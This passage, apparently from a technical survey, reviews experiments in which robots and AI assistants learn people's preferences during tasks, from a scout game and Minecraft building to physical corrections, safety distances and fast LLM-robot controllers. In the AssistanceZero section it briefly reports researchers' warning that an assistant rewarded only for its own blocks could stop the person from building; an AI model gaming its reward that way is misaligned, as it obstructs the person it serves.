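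The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair. The correlation is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. Four goals can be paired in six ways. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that the scouts ordered 60% of pairs correctly, 0.4 means 70% and 0.5 means 75%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing.

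| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players analysed | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Correlation between scouts' estimates and true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Point at which players' estimates of the scouts' weights settled | No improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average minutes of play | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
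| Seconds per round | 81 | 82 | 120 |

The scouts learnt something in every group, and they learnt more from players who saw explanations. Whether the explanations were brief or full made no statistically significant difference to the scouts' estimates. The scouts used the same learning algorithm throughout, so the improvement must have come from the players giving better answers.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the level-2 update helps, because no group played with scouts that used level 1 alone. The results suggest that level 2 needs explanations to work as intended. It assumes that the commander knows roughly what the scouts believe, and players who saw only the proposed routes got no better at judging those beliefs during the game.

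The scouts' estimates settled quickly, after about four rounds (a quarter of the game), but they were still far from accurate. Even in the group with full explanations, the scouts had about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, and another twelve rounds of feedback did little to correct these errors.

Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, 19 failed attention checks during the game. The researchers excluded them, along with 13 others whose alignment scores were statistical outliers, which left 135. Because alignment was also the outcome under study, removing these outliers may make the results look more consistent than they would for everyone who played attentively.

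Explanations did not significantly affect how much the players trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players had little reason to distrust the scouts, which always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. The study shows that the scouts' estimates came closer to the assigned weights, but Yuan and colleagues left the effect of alignment on task performance to future work.

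### What explanations cost in time

Brief explanations added about a second to each round, and the scouts' rank correlation was twice as high with them. Full explanations added about 37 seconds more per round without a significant further gain in what the scouts learnt, but they helped the players understand the scouts' priorities sooner and more accurately. A designer who only wants better feedback could use one-sentence explanations, but full explanations might be worth the extra time for someone who has to decide whether to let the scouts continue unsupervised.

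Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons why better understanding didn't produce better feedback. Players following three scouts and a map may have had no attention left for the extra detail. Or the detail may not have helped them answer, since a player can pick the best of eight combinations with only a rough idea of the scouts' reasoning.

The scouts already try to be concise. They shorten explanations they have given before, and they adjust the form of later ones to the satisfaction scores that players give after each round. The times in the table include these ratings and the researchers' other questions, so ordinary users would be quicker, but still far too slow for a robot that will pass over a laptop in two seconds.

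The game avoids this problem because nothing happens on the map while the player thinks. In *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, a news article from BIGAI, a Beijing institute that took part in the research, project supervisor Yixin Zhu names two-way alignment and real-time performance as the biggest challenges. But the experiment tests real-time performance only in the sense of learning within one task.

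Explanations may be less of a burden when the robot speaks them during a physical task. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports a study in which 18 older adults used speech to change the position, speed and force of an assistive robot as it worked. Participants found the robot more transparent and interactive when it gave spoken feedback than when it didn't. The researchers judged the spoken changes fast enough for real-time use.

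### Why 48 bits were enough

Each round's three yes-or-no answers carry at most three bits, so about 16 rounds carry at most 48. The actual total is lower because players sometimes make mistakes and the scouts can often predict the answer. At 82 seconds a round, the maximum rate is about 0.04 bits a second, compared with the 10 bits a second that people manage in deliberate tasks.

Such a slow channel was usable only because the value space was small. Specifying how 100% is divided among four goals in steps of ten percentage points takes 8.2 bits, and specifying the order of four goals takes 4.6. The first four rounds could convey 12 bits, which is enough in principle for either. But the twenty finely specified weights in the earlier communication example needed 220 bits. At three bits a round, that would take at least 74 rounds, or about 1.7 hours at the pace of the group with brief explanations.

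The building task in *AssistanceZero* has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take at least 1,329 bits, or ten hours of perfect answers in the scout game. An assistant for this task needs good expectations about what people build and more informative feedback than yes or no.

### Learning from a person's own work

The task takes place in the video game Minecraft, where players build with blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house to be built. Both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and they share a reward of 1 point for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one. The person never has to stop to answer a question, because the assistant learns from the person's actions during building. If the person outlines the foundation, the assistant can dig it out. If the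 assistant makes the walls too high and the person breaks one of the excess blocks, the assistant removes the others.

The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, in which the assistant had to learn from the reward alone how to guess the goal and act on that guess. The assistant mostly learnt to do nothing, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

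Their own method separates prediction from action. A neural network reads the history of the game and makes four kinds of output:

- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the person's probable next action
- promising actions for the assistant
- the total reward that the assistant can expect from the current situation.

A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses these outputs to simulate possible continuations and choose an action. Training over many simulated games improves the assistant's predictions and choices together.

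In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method. The person needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house instead of 71%.

The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. This is encouraging for any system that faces deadlines, because nearly all the computationally intensive planning can happen beforehand. During a game, the network adapts to the person through its memory of what has happened so far, without retraining, so testers can examine the same network that people will use. For their evaluations, the researchers limited the search to 20 simulated continuations per action, about as many as an ageing graphics card could run without slowing the game.

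### The importance of a realistic simulated person

An assistant trained in this way depends on its simulated partner. The researchers compared eight such partners, using recordings of five people building houses. After building alone for five minutes, people had completed 42% of a house. A simulated builder that approximated the Boltzmann-rational model had completed 96%, and its actions matched theirs poorly. A builder that only imitated the recordings chose more human-like actions but had completed just 17%. One that combined imitation with planning had completed 44%, close to the human pace.

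Assistants trained with simulated builders that planned purely for reward were also the worst. The Boltzmann-rational model makes it easy to derive formulas like the scouts' update, but here it described people so poorly that it would make the assistants less helpful to them.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people compared language-model writing assistants. They preferred an assistant trained with a learned simulation of users to the original assistant 58% of the time. Training with another kind of simulated user made no detectable difference. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which treats conversation as an assistance game, tests its assistant on a simulated user that deliberately differs from the assistant's own model of the user. Otherwise the assistant would know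 exactly how its test user behaves, which it would never know about a real person.

### Sixteen people building houses

*AssistanceZero* also tested its assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. Participants weren't told which kind of helper they had.

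Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. Several remarked on how well it learnt from corrections, saying that it removed a whole set of wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

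This is stronger evidence of useful alignment than the scout game provides, because it measures how much work the assistant saved. The assistant also had to act while the person kept building. But the deadlines were soft, since anyone can remove a misplaced block with one action, whereas coffee spilled on a laptop is harder to undo. The study was small, and because it counted actions, it doesn't establish how much time people saved. As in the scout game, the researchers assigned each person a goal that never changed.

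### When live learning adds little

The scouts started with equal weights and had to learn a person's values from scratch. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested whether live learning still helps when a robot starts with a good guess of those values. Participants guided a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town where gunmen might be hiding. At each site, a robot adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, which cost 5 points of health if a gunman was there. Participants decided for themselves how much health mattered compared with time.

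Each person completed three missions, each with a different version of the adviser. One version kept fixed weights and assumed the person shared them. Another estimated the person's weights but used them only to predict trust and behaviour, and still based its advice on its own weights. The adaptive version adopted the estimated weights as its own.

The adviser learnt from whether people took its advice. It assumed that a person with trust $t$, between 0 and 1, follows a recommendation with probability

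$$t + (1-t)\,q$$

where $q$ is the Boltzmann-rational probability that the person would have chosen that action anyway. A consequence of this model is that an adviser learns little from the agreement of people who trust it. Suppose $t = 0.8$, and the adviser is undecided between a cautious person, for whom $q = 0.9$, and a hurried one, for whom $q = 0.1$. If the person follows the advice, the probability that they are cautious rises only from 50% to 54%. If they ignore it, the probability that they are hurried rises to 90%.

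In one experiment, with 30 students, the adviser started from a prior that the researchers had calculated from earlier participants in the same task. In the other, with 24 students, it started without information about which weights were likely.

| | Fixed weights | Learnt but not adopted | Learnt and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good prior (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
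| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No prior knowledge (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Without a good prior, adopting the person's weights substantially raised trust and agreement, and also lowered workload and frustration. With a good prior, it had no such benefits, and participants said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the fixed one. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adaptations may have made the adaptive adviser seem less predictable.

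The fixed adviser with a good prior earned slightly more trust than the adaptive adviser without one. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it supports the case for offline alignment where good data exist. The data here were unusually good because they came from the same task and student population. An average prior would probably work less well for a more varied group.

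Differences in team performance weren't statistically significant in either experiment. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the same 24 people, suggests that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they could ignore advice that didn't suit them. A misaligned adviser made them work harder but didn't significantly worsen their results. People couldn't protect themselves this way from a robot that acts on its own weights without asking.

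The same paper uses simulations to examine when misalignment damages trust. Simulated people lost trust in an adviser with different priorities mainly when gunmen were common, and kept trusting it when the risk was low. Trust could also be low when the priorities matched. If person and adviser were both extremely cautious, the adviser kept recommending the armoured robot, and the person blamed it for the wasted time at each site that turned out to be empty. A robot that used trust to judge whether it had understood its owner could therefore wrongly conclude either that it had or that it had not.

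## Experiments with physical robots corrected while they move

Yuan and colleagues' scouts waited while the commander thought, but a robot arm carrying a mug keeps moving, and the owner's quickest way to object is to push it. The usual way to handle pushes is *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm yields to a push and returns to the path once the person lets go. If the path crosses a laptop, the owner has to hold the arm aside until the mug has passed.

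*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence of what they want. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea further. Earlier methods used corrections to improve the robot's next attempt, but these researchers wanted it to finish the current task correctly.

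### From a push to a new objective

The robot's state $x$ consists of the positions and velocities of its joints. The robot applies torques $u_R$ to the joints, and a push adds torques $u_H$. The reward at each moment is

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H) - \lambda \lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

where the features $\phi$ measure things such as distance from the laptop, and $\theta$ contains the person's weights for them. The second term penalises the person's effort, so the ideal robot is one that nobody needs to push.

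Only the person knows $\theta$, which makes this a POMDP with $\theta$ as the hidden part of the state. The robot chooses torques and observes pushes, and a Boltzmann-rational model links each push to the person's wishes:

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \theta) \propto e^{Q(x,\, u_R + u_H;\, \theta)}$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the combined torques to someone with wishes $\theta$, assuming that the robot behaves ideally from then on.

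An exact solution would give the best possible response to every push, but computing one takes far too long. The state of a seven-jointed arm has 14 numbers plus one for each weight, all continuous. Losey and colleagues wanted answers within milliseconds to seconds, and they cite a 2017 planner that couldn't find an exact solution to a toy problem with a four-number state in one second. So they simplified the problem in several ways.

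They began by separating inference from planning. After each push, the robot updates its estimate of $\theta$, then plans as if it were about to learn $\theta$ exactly (a *QMDP* approximation). The drawback is that the robot never acts in order to learn. For example, if it is unsure whether the laptop matters, it won't slow down near the laptop to give the owner time to object. Like Yuan and colleagues, they also replaced the belief about $\theta$ with a point estimate, which doesn't show how confident the robot is.

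Planning is still too slow if the robot needs an action for every possible state, so it plans a single path $\xi_R$ and follows it with impedance control. It interprets a push by working out the path that the person seems to want:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

$U_H$ contains the push at the present moment and zeros at all other times, $\mu$ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix $A$ spreads the change smoothly to neighbouring points. The path bends in the direction of the push while its ends stay fixed. This shortcut can't handle preferences about timing, such as wanting the robot to slow down near a child.

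Let $\Phi(\xi)$ be the total of each feature along a path. With a further approximation to the probability of the intended path, the best new estimate is a single gradient step:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\bigr)$$

If the person's path has more of some feature than the robot's path, the weight of that feature rises. For example, if a push raises the total for distance from the laptop by 0.6 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weight of that feature rises by 0.3. The robot then replans the whole path, so it also keeps away from a second laptop further along.

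The replanned path runs from the start of the task instead of from the arm's current position. If it always passed through the point where the person had just pushed the arm, the spring would never pull back. People use that resistance to feel whether the robot has changed its plan or needs another push.

In a simulation small enough for the robot to keep a full belief about $\theta$, the method that kept one had a normalised regret (the shortfall from ideal behaviour) of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the fast method. Impedance control without learning did much worse than either. But both learning methods used the QMDP approximation, so the comparison doesn't measure what a robot loses by never seeking information.

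### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley campus, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup for 15 seconds at a time. It tilted the cup in one task, held it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control, making 120 trials in total.

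With the learning robot, people pushed significantly less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was significantly closer to the right one. On seven-point scales, where higher was better, the average rating for whether the robot understood the person's wishes rose from 1.7 to 5.1, and the rating for how little effort it required rose from 1.25 to 5.1. Participants didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One remarked that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

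There is good evidence that a robot can use a push before the task ends, but the learning problem was very easy. The robot had to learn only one weight per task, and the researchers had already specified which feature mattered. They also assigned the objective, as in the scout game, and showed participants the correct path beforehand.

### When one push changes several features

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints so that only one aspect of its motion changes. In the laptop example, the owner might tilt the mug while moving it aside, which lowers the total for keeping it upright by 0.2. The update then reduces the weight on keeping the mug upright by 0.1, and the owner has to push again to reverse this unintended change.

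Losey and colleagues address this by updating only the feature that changed most, after scaling the features to make them comparable. In the example, the robot would raise the weight on distance from the laptop and leave the other weight unchanged. In simulations with a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards their body, this reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. But the rule relies on the intended change being the largest, so if the owner accidentally tilts the mug more than they move it, the robot learns only from the tilt.

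Twelve people then compared the two rules on a real arm. In one task only the weight for height above the table was wrong, and in the other the weight for the cup's angle was wrong too. The one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and it produced significantly better final estimates when both weights were wrong. When only the height weight was wrong, it preserved the correct angle weight better but was worse at learning the correct height weight.

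People spent no less time or force correcting the robot with the one-at-a-time rule, and the paths it followed were about equally good overall. They did feel that the robot learnt what they intended and that they had less to undo. However, the researchers had told them which rule they were using and how it worked, which may have influenced these ratings.

Both rules also treat successive pushes as independent evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead has the robot reason about how the pushes are connected, which would help when someone needs several pushes to express a single preference.

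### When the robot cannot represent the wish

A robot can't choose the right feature if it doesn't have it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who pushes a cup down towards the table when the robot has no feature for height. Even a robot that keeps a full probability distribution over its hypotheses only compares them with each other, so it may settle on one that fits badly.

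The robot estimates $\beta$, the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann-rational model, together with $\theta$. If a push looks unlikely under every hypothesis, the estimate of $\beta$ falls and the push has less influence on the estimate of $\theta$. A low $\beta$ would normally mean the person acts almost at random, but here it can also mean they are acting sensibly for a reason the robot can't represent.

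Suppose the robot believes that its owner cares about either the laptop or speed and considers the two equally likely. The owner can push the arm sideways, forwards, up or down. If the laptop matters, a sideways push is worth 1, a downward push is worth 0.3 because it moves the arm slightly away from the laptop, and the others are worth nothing. If speed matters, a forward push is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The owner actually cares about height and pushes down.

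With $\beta$ fixed at 5, the probability that the owner cares about the laptop rises from 50% to 81%, although a downward push was very unlikely under either hypothesis. If the robot instead starts with $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 5$ equally likely, the same push raises the probability of $\beta = 0$ to 93% and the probability that the owner cares about the laptop to only 52%. That small change is the right result here, but the robot still hasn't learnt that the owner wants the mug lower. Someone would have to add a height feature or explain the problem in words.

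Bobu and colleagues point out that the method can mistake a missing feature for a slightly careless push, especially if the robot has many hypotheses and one happens to fit the push. More feedback would eventually expose the mismatch, but a person may not have time to give it before the mug reaches the desk.

### Reshaping the learning rule in advance

In *StROL* (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning), Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) criticise both remedies because learning one feature at a time is slow, and a robot that disregards pushes it can't explain may learn nothing from a clumsy person. Their method instead changes the learning rule before anyone uses the robot, so that a wider range of pushes will lead to the right weights.

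Let $e = \theta^* - \theta$ be the difference between the person's true weights and the robot's estimate, and let $\tilde g$ be the update that follows a push. The error shrinks whenever $\lVert e - \alpha \tilde g \rVert^2 < \lVert e \rVert^2$, which rearranges to

$$\alpha^2 \lVert \tilde g \rVert^2 - 2\alpha\, e \cdot \tilde g < 0$$

With a single weight, this means the step $\alpha \tilde g$ must go in the right direction and be less than twice the remaining error. If the estimate is 1 unit too low, a step of 1.5 overshoots but still halves the error. A step of 2.5 leaves the estimate 1.5 units too high. An owner who keeps pushing too hard can therefore make the robot swing between avoiding an object and approaching it.

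StROL adds a correction $\hat g$ to the ordinary update $g$. A neural network learns this correction offline from simulated people, whose wishes come from a prior that the designer supplies and whose pushes contain random errors. Training lowers the left side of the inequality across these examples. As a result, the robot learns the same thing, such as avoiding the laptop, from a range of similar pushes. Mehta and colleagues limit $\hat g$ to the size of $g$, so it can cancel but not reverse the ordinary update.

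In simulations with a robot arm, StROL did better than the earlier rules, even when people's pushes were noisier than those it had trained on. When its prior was wrong, it did no better than the earlier rules.

Twelve people then physically taught a robot arm three tasks, such as carrying a cup to a plate while avoiding a pitcher. They used StROL, the one-at-a-time rule and Bobu and colleagues' confidence-based rule in varying order. With StROL, they spent significantly less time correcting the robot, and the robot learnt significantly better paths. Some people gave up on the other two rules after a few corrections. StROL's prior included two of the three tasks, so the average result partly reflects advance knowledge of what people would want.

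StROL therefore combines offline alignment with alignment during interaction. The designer's expectations make ordinary preferences easier to teach in a few seconds, but could make unusual ones harder. Mehta and colleagues warn that without a limit on $\hat g$, the robot might be unable to learn any preference outside its prior.

### Learning a boundary from directions

All these methods learn how to trade goals against each other. Sometimes a person wants to set a limit instead, such as never tilting a full watering pot outside the sink. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, developed a method for learning such limits. In *model predictive control* (MPC), a robot plans a short distance ahead, takes the first step and plans again. Their robot chooses the plan $\xi$ that minimises

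$$B(\xi, \theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma \ln\bigl(-g_\theta(\xi)\bigr)$$

where $J$ is the cost of the task and a plan is safe if $g_\theta(\xi) \le 0$. The second term grows without limit as a plan approaches the boundary of the safe region. The robot has to learn the weights $\theta$ that determine where the boundary lies.

The robot uses only the direction of each correction, so pushing too hard does not affect what it learns. It assumes that the correction points, on average, towards a plan with a lower $B$ under the person's own boundary. It also assumes that the current plan is still safe, since people usually step in before a collision. Each assumption rules out some values of $\theta$. The robot then picks the value at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region.

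With $r$ weights, every correction removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the remaining region, so reducing it to a thousandth of its original volume takes at most 10 corrections with two weights and 66 with ten. If no value in the initial region fits the person's wishes, the estimate drifts to the edge of that region, and the robot can report that it has failed to represent the constraint.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 people, who first used a keyboard to correct robots in two simulated games. They then corrected a real robot arm by hand while it carried a watering pot past a sink. The arm had to learn to pour at least 50 grams of water into the sink on its way.

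| Task | Trials | Success rate | Average corrections when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated drone through a gate | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Moving a simulated arm through a slot | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water with a real arm | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Each update took less than 30 milliseconds in a simple pendulum simulation and about 0.15 seconds in the games, which paused during updates without participants noticing. On the real arm, learning ran as a separate process so it wouldn't delay the controller. These times are short enough for a person who needs a second to react. Losey and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues also call their methods real-time, but they don't report how long an update takes.

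Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. Each correction permanently rules out part of the region, so one mistaken "up" can exclude the correct boundary, and no later correction can bring it back. Averaging several corrections before ruling out each part would help but take longer.

The drone learnt a boundary that matched only the top edge of the gate, because all its targets were above the gate and people had corrected it mainly there. It would have failed with a target below the gate. Live corrections leave this kind of gap wherever the robot hasn't yet made a mistake with someone watching.

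The experiments also relied on safeguards that the robot hadn't learnt. Users could restart a game when the robot crossed the boundary, and the researchers sealed the pot's nozzle until each participant was satisfied with the movement. The theory likewise assumes a separate emergency stop for when corrections come too late.

### Editing the scene and using the moments before a push

Two papers from late 2026 propose ways to get more information from each correction. When someone drags an arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from a nearby cup, and the robot can't tell which object mattered. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) suggests replaying the same robot motion while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's path stays fixed, only the moved object can explain why the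 motion became acceptable.

They tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop needed avoiding. None of their models could identify the laptop from corrections to the robot's path. When the models learnt from edits to the scene instead, one that described each object's position relative to the robot's hand learnt roughly the right area to avoid. Two models that were more flexible learnt to avoid too wide an area. However, when learning from robot corrections, these two were better at picking up a preference for avoiding the laptop only when carrying an open cup.

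The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the results don't show whether ordinary people would find scene editing natural. Their system for collecting edits uses a virtual robot, which lets people demonstrate bad outcomes without damaging anything. Replaying a movement takes time, so this feedback suits teaching a robot between tasks better than stopping a mug in motion.

In November, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from the 120 people in the earlier study of when people choose to intervene. The method turns each correction into comparisons, ranking the corrected movement above what the robot had planned to do next. The most successful version also ranks each moment leading up to the correction below the previous one.

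Comparisons with the robot's planned movement were especially useful for inferring the person's goal. Comparisons from before the correction were better for predicting when the person would step in. Their average error was 0.94 seconds in the tests used to choose the model, compared with 1.18 seconds for the others. Combining both kinds worked well for both purposes. The results also held for people whose corrections were not in the training data, which the earlier study hadn't tested.

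A robot that expected a correction could slow down beforehand. But the forecasts assumed that the robot already knew the person's goal, and every recorded movement ended in a correction, so the model never had to predict whether one would happen. An error of 0.94 seconds is also nearly as long as the one second the robot had to respond in the mug example. Wang tested the method only on recorded data and left using it to change a robot's behaviour to future work.

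### Safety distances that are fixed in advance

A late update in these experiments usually meant a worse path or another push. If the robot might hit someone, the deadline is hard, and engineers don't rely on learning to meet it. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, whose current edition dates from 2025, includes a method called *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors track the distance between a person and the robot, and a safety controller slows or stops the robot before that distance falls below a *protective separation distance*. For constant speeds before braking, this distance is roughly

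$$S = v_H (T_R + T_S) + v_R T_R + B + C + Z$$

Here $v_H$ and $v_R$ are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, $T_R$ is the time the system takes to react, and $T_S$ is the time the robot takes to stop. $B$ is the distance the robot travels while braking, $C$ is how far part of the body can enter the area before the sensors detect it, and $Z$ covers errors in measuring the two positions.

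The person's movement often contributes most. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in 0.3 seconds covers

$$1.6 \times (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 \text{ m}$$

before the robot is still. If the robot is also approaching at 1 m/s and brakes evenly, it travels 0.10 m before it reacts and 0.15 m while stopping. The required distance is then 0.89 m, plus the allowances $C$ and $Z$.

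If the robot waited for a 0.15-second learning update before braking, the person's movement alone would add 0.24 m to the required separation distance. Waiting a second for the person to notice the danger and protest would add 1.6 m. Calculating the distance also requires reaction and stopping times that the robot reliably meets, but Xie and colleagues give only an approximate update time. Engineers therefore measure the reaction and stopping times and set the distance before the robot starts work.

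Separation monitoring also conflicts with learning from pushes, because it would stop the arm before anyone could touch it. A robot that people correct by hand needs different protection, such as limits on contact force and pressure, which engineers also set in advance. ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots, but the same calculations apply to them.

The robot can still learn to adjust its behaviour within these limits. Someone who finds 0.89 m uncomfortably close could teach it to stay two metres away, but it should never learn from a push, however clear, that half a metre is enough.

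## Tests of large language and robot models under time limits

A robot with no feature for height can't infer from its owner's push that the mug should be lower. But the owner can say "Keep it low, or you'll splash the books", and a large language model can interpret both the request and the reason. Such models learn from large amounts of text, so they can usually infer without being told that coffee ruins laptops and that people on the phone dislike noise. The owner only has to explain preferences that are unusual.

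Large language and robot models respond slowly. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), a robot on an assembly task took about 30 seconds to start moving after an instruction. A large model took 17.7 seconds to select the action, and checking it took about 13 more. Switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning can cut each check to a few seconds, but it makes the results less stable.

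A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a language model that also accepts images and has been trained further on recordings of robots, so that it can turn camera images, joint positions and a short instruction such as "pick up the cup" directly into movements. It is faster, but it still can't compute each command in the time available. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of π0, a VLA with 3 billion parameters that has to supply a command every 20 milliseconds but spends 46 milliseconds just processing its inputs. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds even after researchers had optimised it for speed.

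### A slow reasoner paired with a fast controller

One solution is to have a faster system control the agent's actions while a large model processes the request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, built such an agent for Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players act about three times a second. If the human player asks for three chopped tomatoes and later says "one more", the message goes to two language models simultaneously. The smaller one immediately picks a move based on the wording alone, such as chopping a tomato, and a script carries out the individual steps. Meanwhile, the larger one uses the earlier requests to interpret "one more", and the smaller model switches to this interpretation when it arrives. The larger model also checks from time to time whether the agent has fulfilled the request.

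Liu and colleagues compared this agent with versions that lacked one of the two models. They gave each version 30 difficult commands and counted a command as completed if the agent carried it out within a minute in at least three of five attempts. Sixty volunteers then played with the agents, 15 on each of four maps.

| | Larger model only | Smaller model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds from command to first move | 4.16 | 2.30 | 1.07 |
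| Commands with quantities completed, out of 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Hints completed, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Ambiguous commands completed, out of 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Average score with people | 69 | 81 | 116 |

The smaller model was slower when it worked alone, presumably because it also had to read the command history and the state of the kitchen. It also couldn't tell when it had finished a request, so it kept making a soup that nobody was ordering any more. A household robot could make the same mistake if its owner said "leave that cup" during a phone call and the robot never cleared the cup away.

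*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DPT-Agent, which chooses its moves with a *finite-state machine*, a set of rules that specify what to do in each situation. A language model works in the background, where it infers the partner's habits, reviews how the game is going and writes short pieces of code that change the rules. The game advances every quarter of a second, and the agent always has a move ready. But until the new code arrives, the agent follows the old rules, so its move may not respond to what the partner has just done.

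The DPT-Agent design makes slow models usable. With scripted partners, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 55 in DPT-Agent and −43 in a standard agent framework. Scores can be negative because the game deducts points for missed orders. Zhang and colleagues then tested the design with university students and collected 68 valid sets of results. All the agents used the same kind of fast rules. DPT-Agent averaged 112 points on one map and 161 on the other, compared with 98 to 120 for the standard frameworks. The part that infers the partner's habits contributed only eight or nine of those points, about the size of the standard errors, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

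In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) applied the same division of labour to physical robots that cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries. A high-level model receives images of the scene and the user's words, and outputs a short command such as "pick up one slice of bread". A VLA turns the command into motion. The high-level model runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks. When a user said "that's not trash", the robot put back the bowl it had picked up.

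To train the high-level model, Shi and colleagues recorded people operating the robots remotely and divided the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds. Another model then generated requests and interruptions that could have led to each skill. When the high-level model was trained without this dialogue, the robot tended to ignore clarifications and add forbidden ingredients.

An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged whether each high-level command suited both the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy averaged over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, in the same role. GPT-4o's commands often stopped fitting the task once the robot was moving, and one was "pick up bermuda triangle". A vision-language-action model (VLA) working alone didn't react to feedback during the task. When a human expert supplied the high-level commands,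 the robots made almost no errors, so most of Hi Robot's remaining failures came from interpretation rather than movement.

### Computing the next movement during the current one

Below the high-level model, the VLA still has to supply commands faster than it can compute them one at a time. Most VLAs therefore output a *chunk*, a sequence of future commands, and the robot executes part of it before the model supplies another. In Black and colleagues' robot experiments, the VLA produced 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of motion. In the usual arrangement, the robot executes 25 of them and then pauses while the model computes the next chunk.

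Computing the next chunk of actions while the robot carries out the current one removes the pauses, but successive chunks may follow different plans. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching between them causes a violent jerk, and averaging them could send the arm into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' method, *real-time chunking*, makes the new chunk continue the old one. If the computation takes $d$ steps, the robot will have executed $d$ more of the old commands by the time it finishes. The algorithm therefore fixes the first $d$ commands of the new chunk at those values and generates the rest to fit, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. Where the two chunks overlap, it also pulls the new commands towards the old ones. For a chunk of $H$ commands, of which the last $s$ lie beyond the end of the old chunk,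 the strength of this pull on command $i$ (counting from zero) is

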